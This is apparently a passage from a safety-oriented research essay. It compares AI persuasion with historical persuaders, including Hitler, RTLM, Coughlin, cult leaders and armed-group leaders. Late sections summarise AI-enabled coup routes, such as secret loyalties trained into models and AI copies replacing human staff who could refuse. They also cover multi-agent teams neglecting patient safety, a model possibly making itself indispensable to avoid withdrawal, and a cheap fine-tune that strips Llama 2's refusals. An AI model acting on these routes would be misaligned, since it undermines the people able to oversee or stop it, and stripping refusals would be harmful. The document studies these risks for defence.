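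Cost kept many organisations small. Offer-Westort, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Deep canvassing with automated conversational agents*, describe long, personal doorstep conversations as the gold standard for durably changing attitudes on divisive subjects, but say the method is expensive and cannot feasibly reach many groups. Marketing researcher Jacob Teeny, in Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion?*, calls the change AI has brought "the industrialization of influence". Felix Simon, despite his doubts about attention, agrees that persuaders no longer need as many "messy and costly humans".

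Even the movements with the worst outcomes all depended on people who could have refused to help, so an AI that worked without such people might do worse than those movements did. AI models refuse many harmful requests too, but someone who found a way around one copy's refusal would probably have found a way around them all.

The effect of cheaper talk would depend on where the talk takes place. On a doorstep, a canvasser's wage covers both the words and the chance to speak them. In Chen and colleagues' online trial, the words cost five cents and the chance to speak them cost more than $3. AI removes most of the cost of the words but little of the cost of getting someone to listen. A church has an advantage here because its members bring their own friends and relatives, who are already willing to listen.

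The extra capacity AI provides may matter most to people who have no organisation. In *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026) expect that AI will mostly reinforce people's existing habits and that lasting changes in public opinion will remain difficult. But they see some of the greatest effects among "lower-capacity actors", for whom AI loosens the limits on producing content and monitoring others. If a small sect or a single fanatic could run the equivalent of a party's canvassing operation, there would be more persuaders working at that scale, and disasters would become more frequent, even if none of these persuaders exceeded the largest movements of the past.

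### Where the arguments part

If the audience argument is right, AI's extra capacity will mostly go unused, and a developer could keep the lone human persuader as a benchmark, perhaps adjusted modestly upward for skill. If the organisations argument is right, that capacity will give a single operator something like the reach of a movement. The harm would still have human precedents, but they would be civil wars and mass violence rather than cults of a few hundred people.

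A developer might argue in a safety case that AI is nothing new because churches and political parties already had its advantages. The developer would then have to base its worst-case estimate on the worst that churches and parties have done, rather than on lone cult leaders.

The two arguments also cannot both be entirely right about the past. If listeners were always the limit, persuaders would have gained little by recruiting helpers, yet ambitious persuaders nearly always recruited them. Perhaps the helpers mattered because they brought new listeners. If so, the number of conversations a persuader can hold matters less than whether people already trust whoever is talking, and a popular chatbot would be more dangerous than a far larger number of unfamiliar bots.

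## How far time and audience size limited persuaders of the past

In a few historical episodes, a persuader's speaking time or audience changed while the message stayed much the same. A government lifted a speaking ban, a politician chartered an aeroplane, and hills blocked a radio signal from one village but not from the next. The main question in each case is which limit was binding, meaning that relaxing it would have changed the outcome. Most of the evidence concerns votes or religious conversions, which people count carefully, and only the Rwandan evidence concerns killing.

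### Hitler's speeches

People often cite Adolf Hitler as proof of the power of oratory, and the German authorities of the 1920s took the same view. Bavaria banned him from speaking in public in March 1925, and Prussia, Saxony and several other states did the same. Police reported falling attendance at Nazi meetings, and the party did badly in state elections. Bavaria lifted its ban in March 1927. By the election of March 1933 Hitler had made 455 public appearances, with a total attendance of at least 4.5 million. The Nazi share of the national vote rose from less than 3 per cent in 1928 to more than 37 per cent in July 1932.

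Hitler appears to have regained time and used it to win power in Germany. In *Examining a Most Likely Case for Strong Campaign Effects*, Selb and Munzert (2018) tested whether places near his speeches moved towards the Nazis more than other places did. They used election results from about 1,000 counties and cities, and from 3,864 municipalities for one pair of elections.

Hitler's staff favoured places with many voters and, once he began to fly in April 1932, places near an airfield, so simply comparing visited and unvisited counties could mislead. Selb and Munzert therefore estimated how likely each county was to get a visit, and paired each county within ten kilometres of a speech with a similar county that had none. They left out counties just beyond the ten kilometres, whose residents could easily have travelled to listen. They then compared the change in the Nazi vote within each pair,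 a method called difference-in-differences. If the vote rose by 15 points in the visited county and by 14 points in its pair, they would credit the speech with one point. This removes the effect of anything that moved both counties equally, such as rising unemployment.

Most of the differences Selb and Munzert found between places Hitler visited and the places paired with them were within one percentage point of zero, and hardly any were statistically distinguishable from it. Between the elections of 1930 and July 1932, when the Nazi party made its greatest gains, the estimated effect of a visit was negative. In 1930 turnout was about 2.4 points lower in the places Hitler had visited than expected from the paired places. The drop hurt the Communists and left the Nazi share unchanged, and they think Nazi violence around the events kept opponents at home.

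The study also compared places by how many speeches Hitler gave there and how large his crowds were, which is close to a direct test of whether limited time and audience size held him back. The Nazi vote did not differ systematically between places with three or more speeches before an election and places with one. Speeches to crowds of more than 20,000 did no more for the Nazi vote than speeches to crowds of fewer than 5,000. These comparisons are less precise than the main result because two-thirds of the visited places had only one speech, but they give no sign that more speeches or larger crowds would have brought more votes.

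The Hertie School's *Hitler's campaign appearances had little effect on election results* reports an exception in the presidential run-off of April 1932, when he gained one to two percentage points near the places where he spoke. President Paul von Hindenburg, far ahead after the first round, had issued a decree that cut the campaign to six days, and he made no appearances himself. Hitler chartered an aeroplane for the first time and spoke 21 times, as many as five times in one day.

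So extra capacity did bring some votes in that case, but not many. Judging by the average size of the counties Hitler visited, roughly four million voters lived near the 21 speeches. One to two per cent of them is 40,000 to 80,000 votes. Hitler gained more than two million votes between the rounds and still lost.

Air travel alone does not explain Hitler's gain in the presidential run-off of April 1932, because he kept flying afterwards. He made nearly 150 appearances between April and November, and Selb and Munzert found no benefit from them in the parliamentary elections of July and November. The run-off was different because his opponent was silent and the campaign was so short that rivals had little time to answer.

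This design can detect only effects that were stronger near a speech. If Hitler's speeches raised the Nazi vote equally everywhere through the newspapers, comparing the two counties in each pair would have shown no effect. Selb and Munzert think this unlikely, since newspapers were mostly regional, the main media were hostile to Hitler, and the party's own national paper sold few copies.

A more serious gap is that Selb and Munzert measured the speeches' effect on votes but not their other possible effects. Hitler's appearances could have raised money, brought in new members or made the party look energetic. The study's sample of membership files was too small to show whether people joined in the weeks after a speech. These other effects matter for any estimate of harm. A listener who already meant to vote Nazi, but who went home and organised a local branch, would have added little to the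 measured effect of the speech and perhaps a great deal to what the party could do later. An earlier study by Dieter Ohr found that the Nazi vote in Hesse rose more where the party had held local events, and Hitler had spoken in none of the communities Ohr examined. However, the party may have held its events where it was already gaining votes.

Selb and Munzert attribute the Nazi vote to mass unemployment, weak institutions and voters' estrangement from the established parties. Those conditions made millions of Germans willing to vote Nazi, including many who lived nowhere near a speech. Hitler's time and the size of his crowds were therefore not the main limit on the Nazi vote.

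### Radio and the Rwandan genocide

People who dislike a speaker can stay away from a rally, but a popular radio station also reaches people who would never attend one. Radio is therefore a better test than rallies of whether a larger audience makes a persuader more dangerous.

In the spring and summer of 1994, extremists in Rwanda's Hutu-dominated government organised the killing of at least 500,000 people, most of them from the Tutsi minority. Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM), a station Hutu hardliners had founded the year before, called the Tutsi "cockroaches" and urged listeners to exterminate them.

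*Propaganda and Conflict* (Yanagizawa-Drott, 2014) used Rwanda's hills to measure the radio station RTLM's effect on participation in the violence. RTLM had two transmitters, and whether a village could hear them depended largely on whether a hill stood in the way. Yanagizawa-Drott estimated the signal for every 90-metre square of land, then compared villages within the same district, allowing for their altitude and distance from the transmitter. He measured participation by the number of people in each village whom local courts later prosecuted for violence. There were about 77,000 prosecutions for organised violence, mostly of militia members, and about 432,000 prosecutions of other individuals.

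A village with full coverage had 62 to 69 per cent more prosecutions than a village with none. Nationwide, Yanagizawa-Drott attributes about 51,000 participants, or 10 per cent of the total, to the station. The share was 29 per cent for militia violence and 6.5 per cent for violence by other individuals. Coverage by Radio Rwanda, the state station, which broadcast much less incitement, had no detectable effect, so access to a radio alone was not enough.

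These figures suggest that limited reach reduced RTLM's influence. The average village had a signal over only about a fifth of its area, and stronger transmitters would probably have drawn in more killers. The broadcasts' effect may also have grown disproportionately with the size of the local audience. Militia violence did not rise with coverage while only a small part of a village could hear RTLM, but it rose sharply once most of the village could. These estimates are imprecise. One possible explanation for the pattern is that listeners encouraged one another when many heard the same message at once.

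The effect was also about half as strong where the share of Hutu household heads with some primary schooling was six percentage points higher. Yanagizawa-Drott suggests this is because people who could read had access to less extreme newspapers. People outside the militias responded less where Tutsi made up more of the population, perhaps because attacking them looked riskier.

But RTLM's broadcasters also made clear that the government would not punish killing or looting, and that Hutu who refused to join in would be treated as accomplices of the enemy. Militias and soldiers did kill thousands of Hutu who opposed them. Part of the station's effect therefore came from promises and threats that listeners had good reason to believe, and that a persuader without a state behind it could not have made so credibly.

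Other researchers doubt that RTLM mattered as much. In *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects*, the political scientist Straus argues that the signal probably missed large parts of the country, although the killing was national. Straus compared four possible ranges for the station with the dates when violence began in different areas, and none clearly fitted. The international court that tried the station's leaders listed about ten cases in which attackers struck people or places that RTLM had named. Even if the true number were twenty times higher, it would be a tiny share of the killing. Straus still concludes that the radio had a "marginal but real impact", which is not far from an estimate of 10 per cent.

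Gordon Danning, who worked for the free-speech organisation FIRE, raises a different objection in *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?* (2018). He points out that a signal at home does not show whether someone listened. Rwandans heard the radio in bars, taxis and markets, and many farmed on slopes, where reception was better than in the valleys. One militia member spent his mornings on the roof of his shop with a radio to his ear, then climbed down to tell people what he had heard. Danning also removed radio reception from Yanagizawa-Drott's statistical model. According to FIRE's *Research casts more doubt on the assumption that ‘hate speech’ causes violence*, this made almost no difference to how well the model predicted.

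These objections make the figure less reliable, but they do not show the effect was zero. If people from villages without a signal listened elsewhere, the two groups of villages differed less in what they heard than the maps suggest, which would normally make the estimated effect too small. Even if the station caused a tenth of the violence, knowing which villages received its signal would add little to a prediction that already accounted for village population and location.

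The two sides agree that people did much of the persuading face to face. Danning cites Straus's interviews with 210 perpetrators, most of whom said that local men had mobilised them. Yanagizawa-Drott estimates that RTLM added 22,000 militia participants, only 6,000 of them through its direct effect on villages that could hear it. The other 16,000 came from its influence on neighbouring villages, probably because local leaders who had heard the broadcasts went there to recruit. A wider signal would have added participants largely by reaching more of these recruiters.

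### Radio in Germany and the United States

Radio in Germany first hurt the Nazis and then helped them. *Radio and the Rise of The Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) compared areas with better and worse access to radio. While the democratic government controlled the news bulletins and slanted them in its own favour, Nazi support grew more slowly in areas with better access. Pro-Nazi broadcasts began after Hitler became chancellor in January 1933, and during the campaign for the last competitive election that March, Nazi support grew faster in those areas.

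Before 1933 Hitler spoke to millions of people in person, with little measurable effect on how they voted. In 1933 radio gave him listeners who had not come to hear him, and some control over what else they heard. In Zaller's terms, radio helped with reception, but acceptance still depended on the listener. According to Danning, Adena and colleagues also found that Nazi radio increased denunciations of Jews in places with a long history of antisemitism and reduced them where antisemitism had historically been weak. Limited reach held the Nazis back before 1933, but even a state broadcaster could not make every audience receptive.

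Charles Coughlin, a Catholic priest in the Detroit area who held no public office, drew 30 million listeners a week in the 1930s with a radio programme that mixed populism with antisemitism and sympathy for fascism. Wang (2021), in *Media, Pulpit, and Populist Persuasion*, found that exposure to the programme reduced Franklin Roosevelt's share of the vote in the 1936 presidential election. Like the Rwandan study, Wang's relies on terrain that strengthened or weakened the signal. According to Sciencenews.dk's *Tianyi Wang*, an increase in exposure of one standard deviation, a typical difference between places, lowered Roosevelt's share by about two percentage points.

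Wang also estimated a persuasion rate, roughly the share of listeners whom Coughlin turned against Roosevelt. In the American Economic Association's *Research Highlights Podcast*, Wang puts it at about 28 per cent, compared with 6 to 20 per cent in most studies of news media. The effect was larger among Catholics. It also outlasted the broadcasts, since places that had heard more of Coughlin were more likely to form a local branch of the pro-Nazi German-American Bund.

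Of all these cases, Coughlin's is the best evidence that one person with a huge audience can change what people do. But he could not get his listeners to do whatever he wanted. He allied with other populists to run a third-party candidate against Roosevelt, and the campaign "failed spectacularly" (Finn, 2016, *Charles Coughlin*). Although many listeners were willing to turn against Roosevelt, far fewer would support Coughlin's candidate.

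Father Coughlin's influence ended because other people had the power to silence him, not because he ran out of listeners or time. A persuader who depends on a transmitter and a superior's permission can lose both in a day. In 1942 his archbishop ordered him to stop all non-pastoral activity, and The Mirror News' *A Look Back at the History of Father Coughlin* reports that he complied under threat of being defrocked. He remained a parish priest until 1966.

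### Hours per convert

Door-to-door missionary work gives a better idea than rallies or broadcasts of how much individual attention it takes to change someone's life, because it involves more dialogue. Jehovah's Witnesses kept unusually detailed records of this work. Until 2023, ordinary members reported how many hours they preached each month. Their report for the 2023 service year, the last to total preaching hours worldwide, lists about 1.79 billion hours and 269,517 baptisms, or roughly 6,650 hours for each baptism.

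At 2,000 working hours a year, a full-time preacher would need more than three years to convert one person. A persuader working 14 hours a day would convert about 31 people in 40 years. Both figures are crude. Some of the newly baptised grew up in Witness families, so converting an outsider must have taken longer on average. The preaching hours also included time on doorsteps where nobody wanted to talk and Bible lessons with people who were already interested.

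Time looks like a binding limit here, more than in any of the political cases. A million AI instances could supply 1.79 billion hours in about 75 days, but they would bring in 270,000 converts only if an extra hour produced as many converts as the average one. There is reason to doubt that, because Witnesses have been calling on many of the same streets for decades and the people most open to the message may already have heard it. Mercier's point that people join a religious group largely for its company also applies, since converts enter a congregation that meets every week.

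In *The Making of a Moonie* (1984), the sociologist Eileen Barker followed about 1,000 people who had attended residential workshops in the London area in 1979. The workshops were run by the Unification Church, a new religion that critics accused of brainwashing. The guests had chosen to give up at least a weekend, and church members gave them close attention throughout. About 90 per cent did not join, and most of those who did left within two years, so the church kept fewer than 50 of every 1,000 guests.

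More hours with the same guests would probably not have persuaded many more of them, since most went home unconvinced after days of attention. But a success rate of one in ten is far from negligible if the aim is something worse than church membership. The church's main difficulty was finding people who would come for a weekend at all, so the number of willing listeners limited workshops like these more than time did.

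Election campaigns are the clearest case in which extra hours and a larger audience made little difference. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman (2018) combined 40 earlier field experiments on American general elections with nine of their own, in which campaigns had contacted some voters and not others. Their best estimate of the average effect of campaign contact and advertising on which candidate people chose was zero. If that estimate is right, more contacts of the same kind would not win over more voters. Experiments with AI conversations have since found larger shifts, mostly among volunteers.

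Kalla and Broockman found two exceptions. Contact long before election day could change people's preferences immediately afterwards, but the change faded. Contact also worked when a candidate held unusually unpopular positions and the opposing campaign spent heavily on identifying persuadable voters. Identifying them takes a great many conversations, so a persuader with unlimited time would have an advantage.

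The same may be true of the missionaries, who spent some of their 6,650 hours per baptism looking for people willing to listen. Unlimited time would help much less in an election between two well-known candidates, where most voters have already heard from both sides and made up their minds.

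## Death, successors and lieutenants

Besides having limited speaking time and audiences, human persuaders die, and they need helpers to reach beyond the people in front of them. An AI model has no natural lifespan, but this gives it little advantage if followers usually carry on after their founder dies. If followers usually drift away instead, death has helped to keep H, the most harm any human has done by words alone, as low as it is.

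Lone persuaders seldom leave records that would settle this, so researchers have instead studied national rulers and the heads of armed groups. Both have subordinates and some means of force, so they are imperfect stand-ins for someone who can only persuade.

### Rulers who die in office

In *Do Leaders Matter?* (2005), the economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken asked whether a country's economic growth changes when its leader does. They looked only at leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents, because the timing of such deaths has little to do with the economy, whereas a bad economy often causes other changes of leader. They found 57 usable cases between 1945 and 2000.

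For each death, they compared average growth in the five years before with the average in the five years after. Growth fluctuates anyway, so they tested whether it changed more around these deaths than it ordinarily would. They squared each change, divided it by the variance expected from chance, and averaged the results. An average of 1 would mean that leaders made no difference. The actual average was 1.31.

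The excess over 1, which is 0.31, gives the size of the effect. Annual growth in these countries had a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points, so its variance was about 36. Dividing that by the five years and multiplying by 0.31 gives about 2.2, whose square root is about 1.5. So a leader one standard deviation better than average, or better than about five in six, adds roughly 1.5 percentage points to growth every year. When Jones and Olken pretended that each leader had died five or six years earlier, the effect disappeared, as it should have if the real deaths caused it.

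The effect came from the deaths of autocrats, for whom the figure rose to 2.1 percentage points, and it was strongest where the ruler faced no political parties or legislature. The deaths of democratic leaders had no detectable effect on growth. China's economy grew by 1.7 per cent a year under Mao Zedong and by 5.9 per cent a year after his death. Mozambique's economy shrank by 7.7 per cent a year under Samora Machel, who died in an air crash in 1986, and has grown since.

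Across all 57 deaths, though, the average change in growth was almost exactly zero, because successors were sometimes better and sometimes worse. If a successor is roughly a random draw from the pool of possible leaders, they could be better or worse than an ordinary ruler, but they will almost certainly be better than the worst ruler on record. Death may therefore have done little to reduce typical harm but a lot to cut short the extreme cases in the severity tail, which determine H.

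Jones and Olken's study measured economic growth, which is very different from harm done by persuasion. They found no unusual change in wars after leaders died, but wars are too rare for 57 cases to show much. *Leader Value Added*, a later paper on the same question, notes that their growth finding reveals little about what any particular leader contributed.

### Armed groups that lose their leaders

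Leaders of armed groups are closer to persuaders, because most have no legal authority and must win and hold their followers. Governments try hard to kill or capture these leaders, a tactic researchers call decapitation. Whether it works is disputed.

The political scientist Jenna Jordan collected 298 cases from 1945 to 2004 in which one of 96 groups lost a leader to death or arrest. She counted a case as a success if the group was then inactive for two years, and only 17 per cent met this test, according to University of Chicago Magazine's *Rethinking the rolling heads*. Losing a leader seemed to help groups survive. The Dish's *Cutting The Head Off The Snake* (2011) reports that 53 per cent of the groups that had lost a leader eventually fell apart, compared with 70 per cent of those that had not.

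That last comparison is flawed because the police have much more time to catch the leader of a group that lasts 30 years than the leader of one that collapses in its second year. Losing a leader is therefore partly a result of surviving, and the raw percentages can make decapitation look useless or even harmful when it isn't.

Bryan Price, a US Army officer, avoided this problem in *Targeting Top Terrorists* (2012). He followed 207 groups that were active between 1970 and 2008 and had carried out at least four attacks and killed at least one person. For each year, he checked which of the groups still active ended. Groups that had lost a leader were 3.6 to 6.7 times as likely to end, depending on how long he assumed the effect lasted. Unlike in Jordan's data, groups that had lost a leader ended more often even in raw percentages, at 71 per cent against 58 per cent of the others. Price's 2019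 book of the same title reaches the same conclusion.

Another worry is that governments might catch leaders mainly when a group is already losing. To address this, the political scientist Patrick Johnston compared successful attempts on leaders with near misses, reasoning that luck often decides between them. In 1916, for example, American agents poisoned the coffee of the Mexican rebel Pancho Villa, who reportedly drank half of it and was only mildly ill. Johnston's *Does Decapitation Work?* (2012) covers 118 attempts, 46 of which removed the leader, in 90 counterinsurgency campaigns. A campaign was 27 percentage points more likely to end in the year of a successful attempt than in the year of a failed one, and the government was 32 points more likely to win. In an ordinary year, about 9 per cent of campaigns ended. Violence was also more likely to fall after a successful attempt.

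Jordan (2012), in *Article Review 15*, praised both studies but considered neither conclusive. She argued that a failed attempt can kill bystanders and win the group sympathy, so the harm from failures may explain some of the gap Johnston found. Only a comparison with groups that nobody had attacked would show what decapitation achieves. She also pointed out that just 30 per cent of Price's groups ended within two years of losing a leader. If a group lasts another ten years, something else may have ended it.

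These results conflict less than they seem to. Suppose that three groups in 100 end in an ordinary year and that losing a leader multiplies the risk by five. Fifteen in 100 would then end each year, and 72 would still be active two years later. Observers could call that a failure because most groups did not collapse quickly, or a success because more groups ended than usual.

Price and Jordan both find that losing a leader does more damage to younger groups. In Price's estimate, a group that loses its leader in its first year is nearly nine times as likely to end as one that does not. The effect halves in about ten years and may be gone after twenty. The Wilson Quarterly's *No Martyr Left Behind* (2010) reports that in Jordan's data nearly a third of groups under ten years old dissolved after losing a leader, while no group 40 or older did. Johnston found a larger effect in campaigns more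 than ten years old, but Jordan suspects that finer age brackets would have changed that result.

Jordan and Price disagree about how well religious groups survive the loss of a leader. These groups matter here because cults are among the first examples people give of harm by persuasion. Fewer than 5 per cent of the religious groups Jordan studied fell apart after losing a leader. Price found that religious groups were hard to destroy while their leader remained, but almost five times as likely as nationalist groups to end once the leader had gone. His examples include Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released nerve gas on the Tokyo underground in 1995. Police arrested its leader during the 1990s, and its membership fell by more than 90 per cent over the decade.

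Price's other example is the Order of the Solar Temple, which he says ceased to exist after its leader's suicide. The leaders died with about 50 followers in Switzerland and Canada in October 1994. Their deaths stopped recruitment, but the group's beliefs led to the deaths of another 16 members in a ritual in France in December 1995 and five more in Quebec in 1997.

Death seems to have limited the harm caused by personal followings, especially new ones. It did much less to limit the harm caused by established organisations, which were mostly responsible for the worst human harms.

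### How authority outlives a person

In *Economy and Society*, published posthumously in 1922, the German sociologist Max Weber explained how some followings outlast their leader. He described three reasons people accept someone's authority: they believe in the rules that give the person office, they follow custom, or they see the person as having an extraordinary gift, which he called charisma. Charisma depends on what followers believe, whatever the leader is really like, and it is unstable. A prophet whose miracles stop loses it, and no one obviously inherits it when the leader dies.

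But by then the followers have friends in the group, positions of trust and often a living to lose. So they look for a way to transfer the leader's authority to someone else, a process Weber called the routinisation of charisma. They can search for a new leader by signs, as Tibetan monks search for the child who is the next Dalai Lama. The old leader can name a successor, or the authority can pass down a family. Followers can also attach it to an office, so that a priest's blessing counts whether or not the priest is impressive.

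Authority of this kind survives the founder's death, but in a changed form. The rules that protect the successor also bind him, and he cannot easily announce a new revelation that contradicts the founder's. Disciples who gave up everything become officials who expect salaries and promotion. A movement that set out to overturn the existing order acquires property and staff to protect. Most founders with extreme aims would therefore be disappointed by their successors.

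A leader's death does not always make an organisation less dangerous. In *No Silver Bullets*, Tankel's 2021 roundtable on Jordan's work, Craig Whiteside describes how the Islamic State deliberately routinised its leadership. After American forces killed its founder, Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, in June 2006, the group replaced him with a low-profile bureaucrat who had the right religious training and ancestry, and it taught its members that legitimacy belonged to the post. Its greatest conquests and its declaration of a caliphate came in 2014, eight years after Zarqawi's death. In 2019 it appointed a caliph without revealing his real name, and none of its provinces abroad broke away.

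Jordan built a general theory on cases like this one. She attributes groups' resilience to bureaucracy, popular support and ideology, and she tested the theory on more than 1,000 killings and arrests in 180 groups. Hamas, one of her case studies, had survived 81 of them (NDU Press, 2023). In *Attacking the Leader, Missing the Mark*, Jordan used the theory to predict that al-Qaeda would not decline much after Osama bin Laden's death.

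An AI persuader could in principle avoid the choice Weber described, because the same AI that won the first followers could still be talking to their grandchildren, with no heir to disappoint them and no officials to tone the message down. Actual models may not last that long.

### The trouble with helpers

Long before a persuader dies, he faces the problem of getting other people to do what he wants. The political scientist Jacob Shapiro describes this problem in secret violent groups in *The Terrorist's Dilemma* (2013).

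Shapiro starts from a leader who wants enough violence against chosen targets to frighten a government, but not so much that sympathisers turn away. He needs recruits to carry out the attacks, but some want more bloodshed than he does, some want the money and some put their own survival first. Because the group is in hiding, he cannot watch them. If a cell spends its budget on itself and then blames the police for a cancelled attack, he cannot easily check.

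The leader of a secret group can ask for receipts and reports, as an ordinary employer would, but every report is evidence, and a police officer who seizes one laptop may learn the names of everyone on the payroll. The dilemma in the title is that the more closely a leader controls the group, the easier the group is to find. If he stops writing things down, the group becomes safer, but he loses control of the violence.

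Price argues that leaders mostly choose secrecy, partly because they fear that a deputy who knows how everything works could take over. Abimael Guzmán, who led Peru's Shining Path, prepared nobody to command in his absence, and police crippled the group by capturing him in 1992. The Palestinian militant Abu Nidal had 170 of his own followers killed in one night because he suspected a plot. Fear of lieutenants thus makes death a tighter limit, because a leader who distrusts his deputies leaves no one able to replace him.

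Jordan replies that many groups keep records despite the danger. The Iraqi branch of al-Qaeda ran a bureaucracy, partly to be more efficient and partly to impress local people. This hurt the group in 2007, when American forces found its personnel files on foreign recruits near the town of Sinjar. Bin Laden also kept close control of al-Qaeda's planning, and the raid that killed him produced what Price describes as the largest intelligence find since the attacks of September 2001.

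Lieutenants make outcomes less predictable for a leader and sometimes cause more deaths than he asked for. In 2005 al-Qaeda's deputy leader, Ayman al-Zawahiri, wrote to Zarqawi questioning his attacks on Shia civilians and his filmed beheadings, because they were costing the movement support. Zarqawi carried on.

### The order to destroy Germany

Germany in March 1945 is a well-documented case of subordinates refusing their leader's orders. On 19 March, after American troops had crossed the Rhine, Hitler ordered the destruction of all military, transport, communications, industrial and supply installations in Germany that the enemy could use. Army commanders were to destroy railways and bridges, and the Nazi party's regional chiefs were to destroy factories and utilities. Had they fully obeyed, the Germans who survived the war would have had little power, transport or food.

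Albert Speer, the armaments minister, had already argued against such a policy. He drove around the Ruhr and other regions and persuaded commanders, party chiefs and factory managers to delay. On 30 March he got Hitler to sign a further order that put his own ministry in charge of the industrial demolitions. He used that authority to have plants temporarily disabled instead. The army blew up many bridges, but most of the factories survived.

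Much of this story comes from Speer, who told it while on trial for his life at Nuremberg and again in his memoirs. Later historians give more credit to managers, workers and local officials who wanted to keep their livelihoods, and to the speed of the Allied advance. Either way, the order needed thousands of people to carry it out, and enough of them had reasons not to.

The timing of the refusals suggests that human helpers are not a reliable safeguard. Speer had run Hitler's war production for three years, with millions of forced labourers, and had not obstructed it. Lieutenants had carried out nearly all of Hitler's earlier orders before they stopped one of his last. Speer and the others refused when the war was plainly lost, Hitler could no longer reward or punish many of them, and the target was their own country.

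### Copies in place of lieutenants

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (Forethought, 2025) that AI could remove a safeguard against seizures of power. In the past, anyone who seized power needed soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep the state running, and those people could refuse. If AI systems can do the same work, a small group, or even one person, could do without them.

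"AI-Enabled Coups" describes three ways a small group could use AI to seize power. The head of a state or company could replace human staff with AI systems loyal to that one leader. Someone with access to a model's training could give it a secret loyalty, which might then spread to every institution that used the model. Or a few people could have sole access to the most capable systems and use them for planning, weapons development or hacking. The proposed remedies include models that refuse to help with a coup, independent checks for hidden loyalties, and wider sharing of access so that no small group has an overwhelming lead.

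That argument concerns people who already control powerful institutions, and much of the danger it describes comes from machines that do physical or technical work. An AI that can only talk would replace a narrower set of lieutenants. Copies of it could do much of the work of canvassers, recruiters, teachers, propagandists and bookkeepers, who mostly work with words. The operator would still need people for physical tasks, so fewer people could refuse, and those who could would be the ones carrying out the violence.

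The argument also assumes that copies do as their operator wishes and agree with one another. Sotala expected copies without self-interest to avoid the usual problems of teamwork. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in *Aligning AI Teams*, which compared single AI agents with teams in which every member ran on the same model. They used five of Anthropic's Claude models.

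In one task, the agents had to write a program that decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions asked them to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 a patient. They could not do both, so they had to decide how much to prioritize safety over cost. Some runs used a single agent. In others, a manager agent divided the work among eight programmer agents. Each agent had its own conversation and saw only what the others sent it or saved in a shared folder.

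The teams' programs missed more sepsis cases than the single agents' programs. The team's detection rate was about 59 percentage points lower with Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, and 36 and 35 points lower with the next two. The gap was small for the other two. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the teams using the other models fell 12 to 17 points short. An operator therefore could not have predicted a team's behavior from that of one copy, or from a team's behavior on a different task.

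None of the copies in these teams rebelled, but each kept so closely to its assigned work that none took responsibility for preventing harm to patients. Srinivasan and colleagues had another model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the finished program, noticed that it was missing patients, and tried to fix it. Teams did all three less often. Across the five models, these behaviours accounted for 84 per cent of the safety gap on the sepsis task. They explained the gap on the news task much less well, and did so consistently for only one model.

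Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility, and first studied it in human bystanders who each assume that someone else will call for help. Sotala's copies were supposed to be immune because they would gain nothing by shirking. These copies also had nothing to gain by shirking, but they still failed to catch harm.

Having the copies review each other's work did not reliably solve the problem, and neither did a group chat. The best results came from putting one agent in charge of the safety of the whole system, with the power to change anyone's work, and having the manager write down the safety requirements at the start. In a third test, agents wrote proposals for consulting clients, whose requests included help with evading sanctions and manipulating election sentiment. Teams running on the oldest model wrote less ethical proposals than a single agent did, and adding an ethics lead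 closed the gap. The gap was smaller for most of the newer models.

The tasks were not persuasion campaigns, and all the models came from one company. Still, the results suggest that copies would not be perfect lieutenants, since an operator who wants a precise result from a thousand of them will need some of the management that a human organisation needs. But an operator who wants something harmful may find a team more convenient than a single copy, because no member takes responsibility for the whole. Speer could obstruct the demolitions because he knew what their combined effect would be, but a copy assigned to answer one person's questions about God has no information about what the other copies are telling everyone else.

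Copies do not entirely escape Shapiro's dilemma either. They coordinate through messages and stored files, and a company that rents out the model can read much of this material. Anthropic relied on such access for its reports on propaganda networks that used Claude. But copies can keep perfect records without envy or gossip, and an operator who runs the model on private computers exposes far less.

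### How long a model lasts

A hosted model runs on its developer's computers, so the developer decides how long it stays available. So far, hosted models have had short lifespans. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and made it the main model in ChatGPT. On 7 August 2025 the company launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from the models users could choose.

Many users were upset. Some had grown attached to GPT-4o's warm manner and found its replacement, GPT-5, cold. Within a day or so, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to bring GPT-4o back for paying subscribers, and the company also made GPT-5 friendlier. In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT, saying that only about 0.1 per cent of users still chose it on a given day. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, so that was still hundreds of thousands of people. Users protested again, but OpenAI removed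 the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026.

GPT-4o was available in ChatGPT for 21 months, which is shorter than the career of almost any human persuader in this history. But its retirement was less final than a death, because a company that has stored a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can run the model again. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists.

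The first round of protest resembled the succession problem Weber described, as some users refused to accept the successor OpenAI had named. OpenAI gave them GPT-4o back for six months, although nothing suggests that the model had tried to bring this about. If a model did try to make itself indispensable, its users might defend it similarly. Developers should therefore not assume that they can always withdraw a hosted model quietly, though OpenAI did eventually withdraw GPT-4o.

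A company that hosts its model can also silence it, as Coughlin's archbishop could silence him, and can do so everywhere within a day. This makes the model easier to stop than the head of an armed group, whom governments may hunt for years.

Nobody can withdraw a model once its weights are public. Many developers publish weights for anyone to download and run, and a developer that changes its mind can remove the file from its own site but not from other people's disks. Weights can also spread after a limited release. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers. About a week later someone posted them on a public forum, and the model continued to circulate even though Meta asked websites to take copies down.

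People can also retrain downloaded models to stop refusing requests. In 2023, Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish showed that they could undo the safety training of Meta's Llama 2 models with one graphics chip and less than $200. A leader has to win over each reluctant human lieutenant separately, but one round of retraining removes the refusals from every copy of the retrained model.

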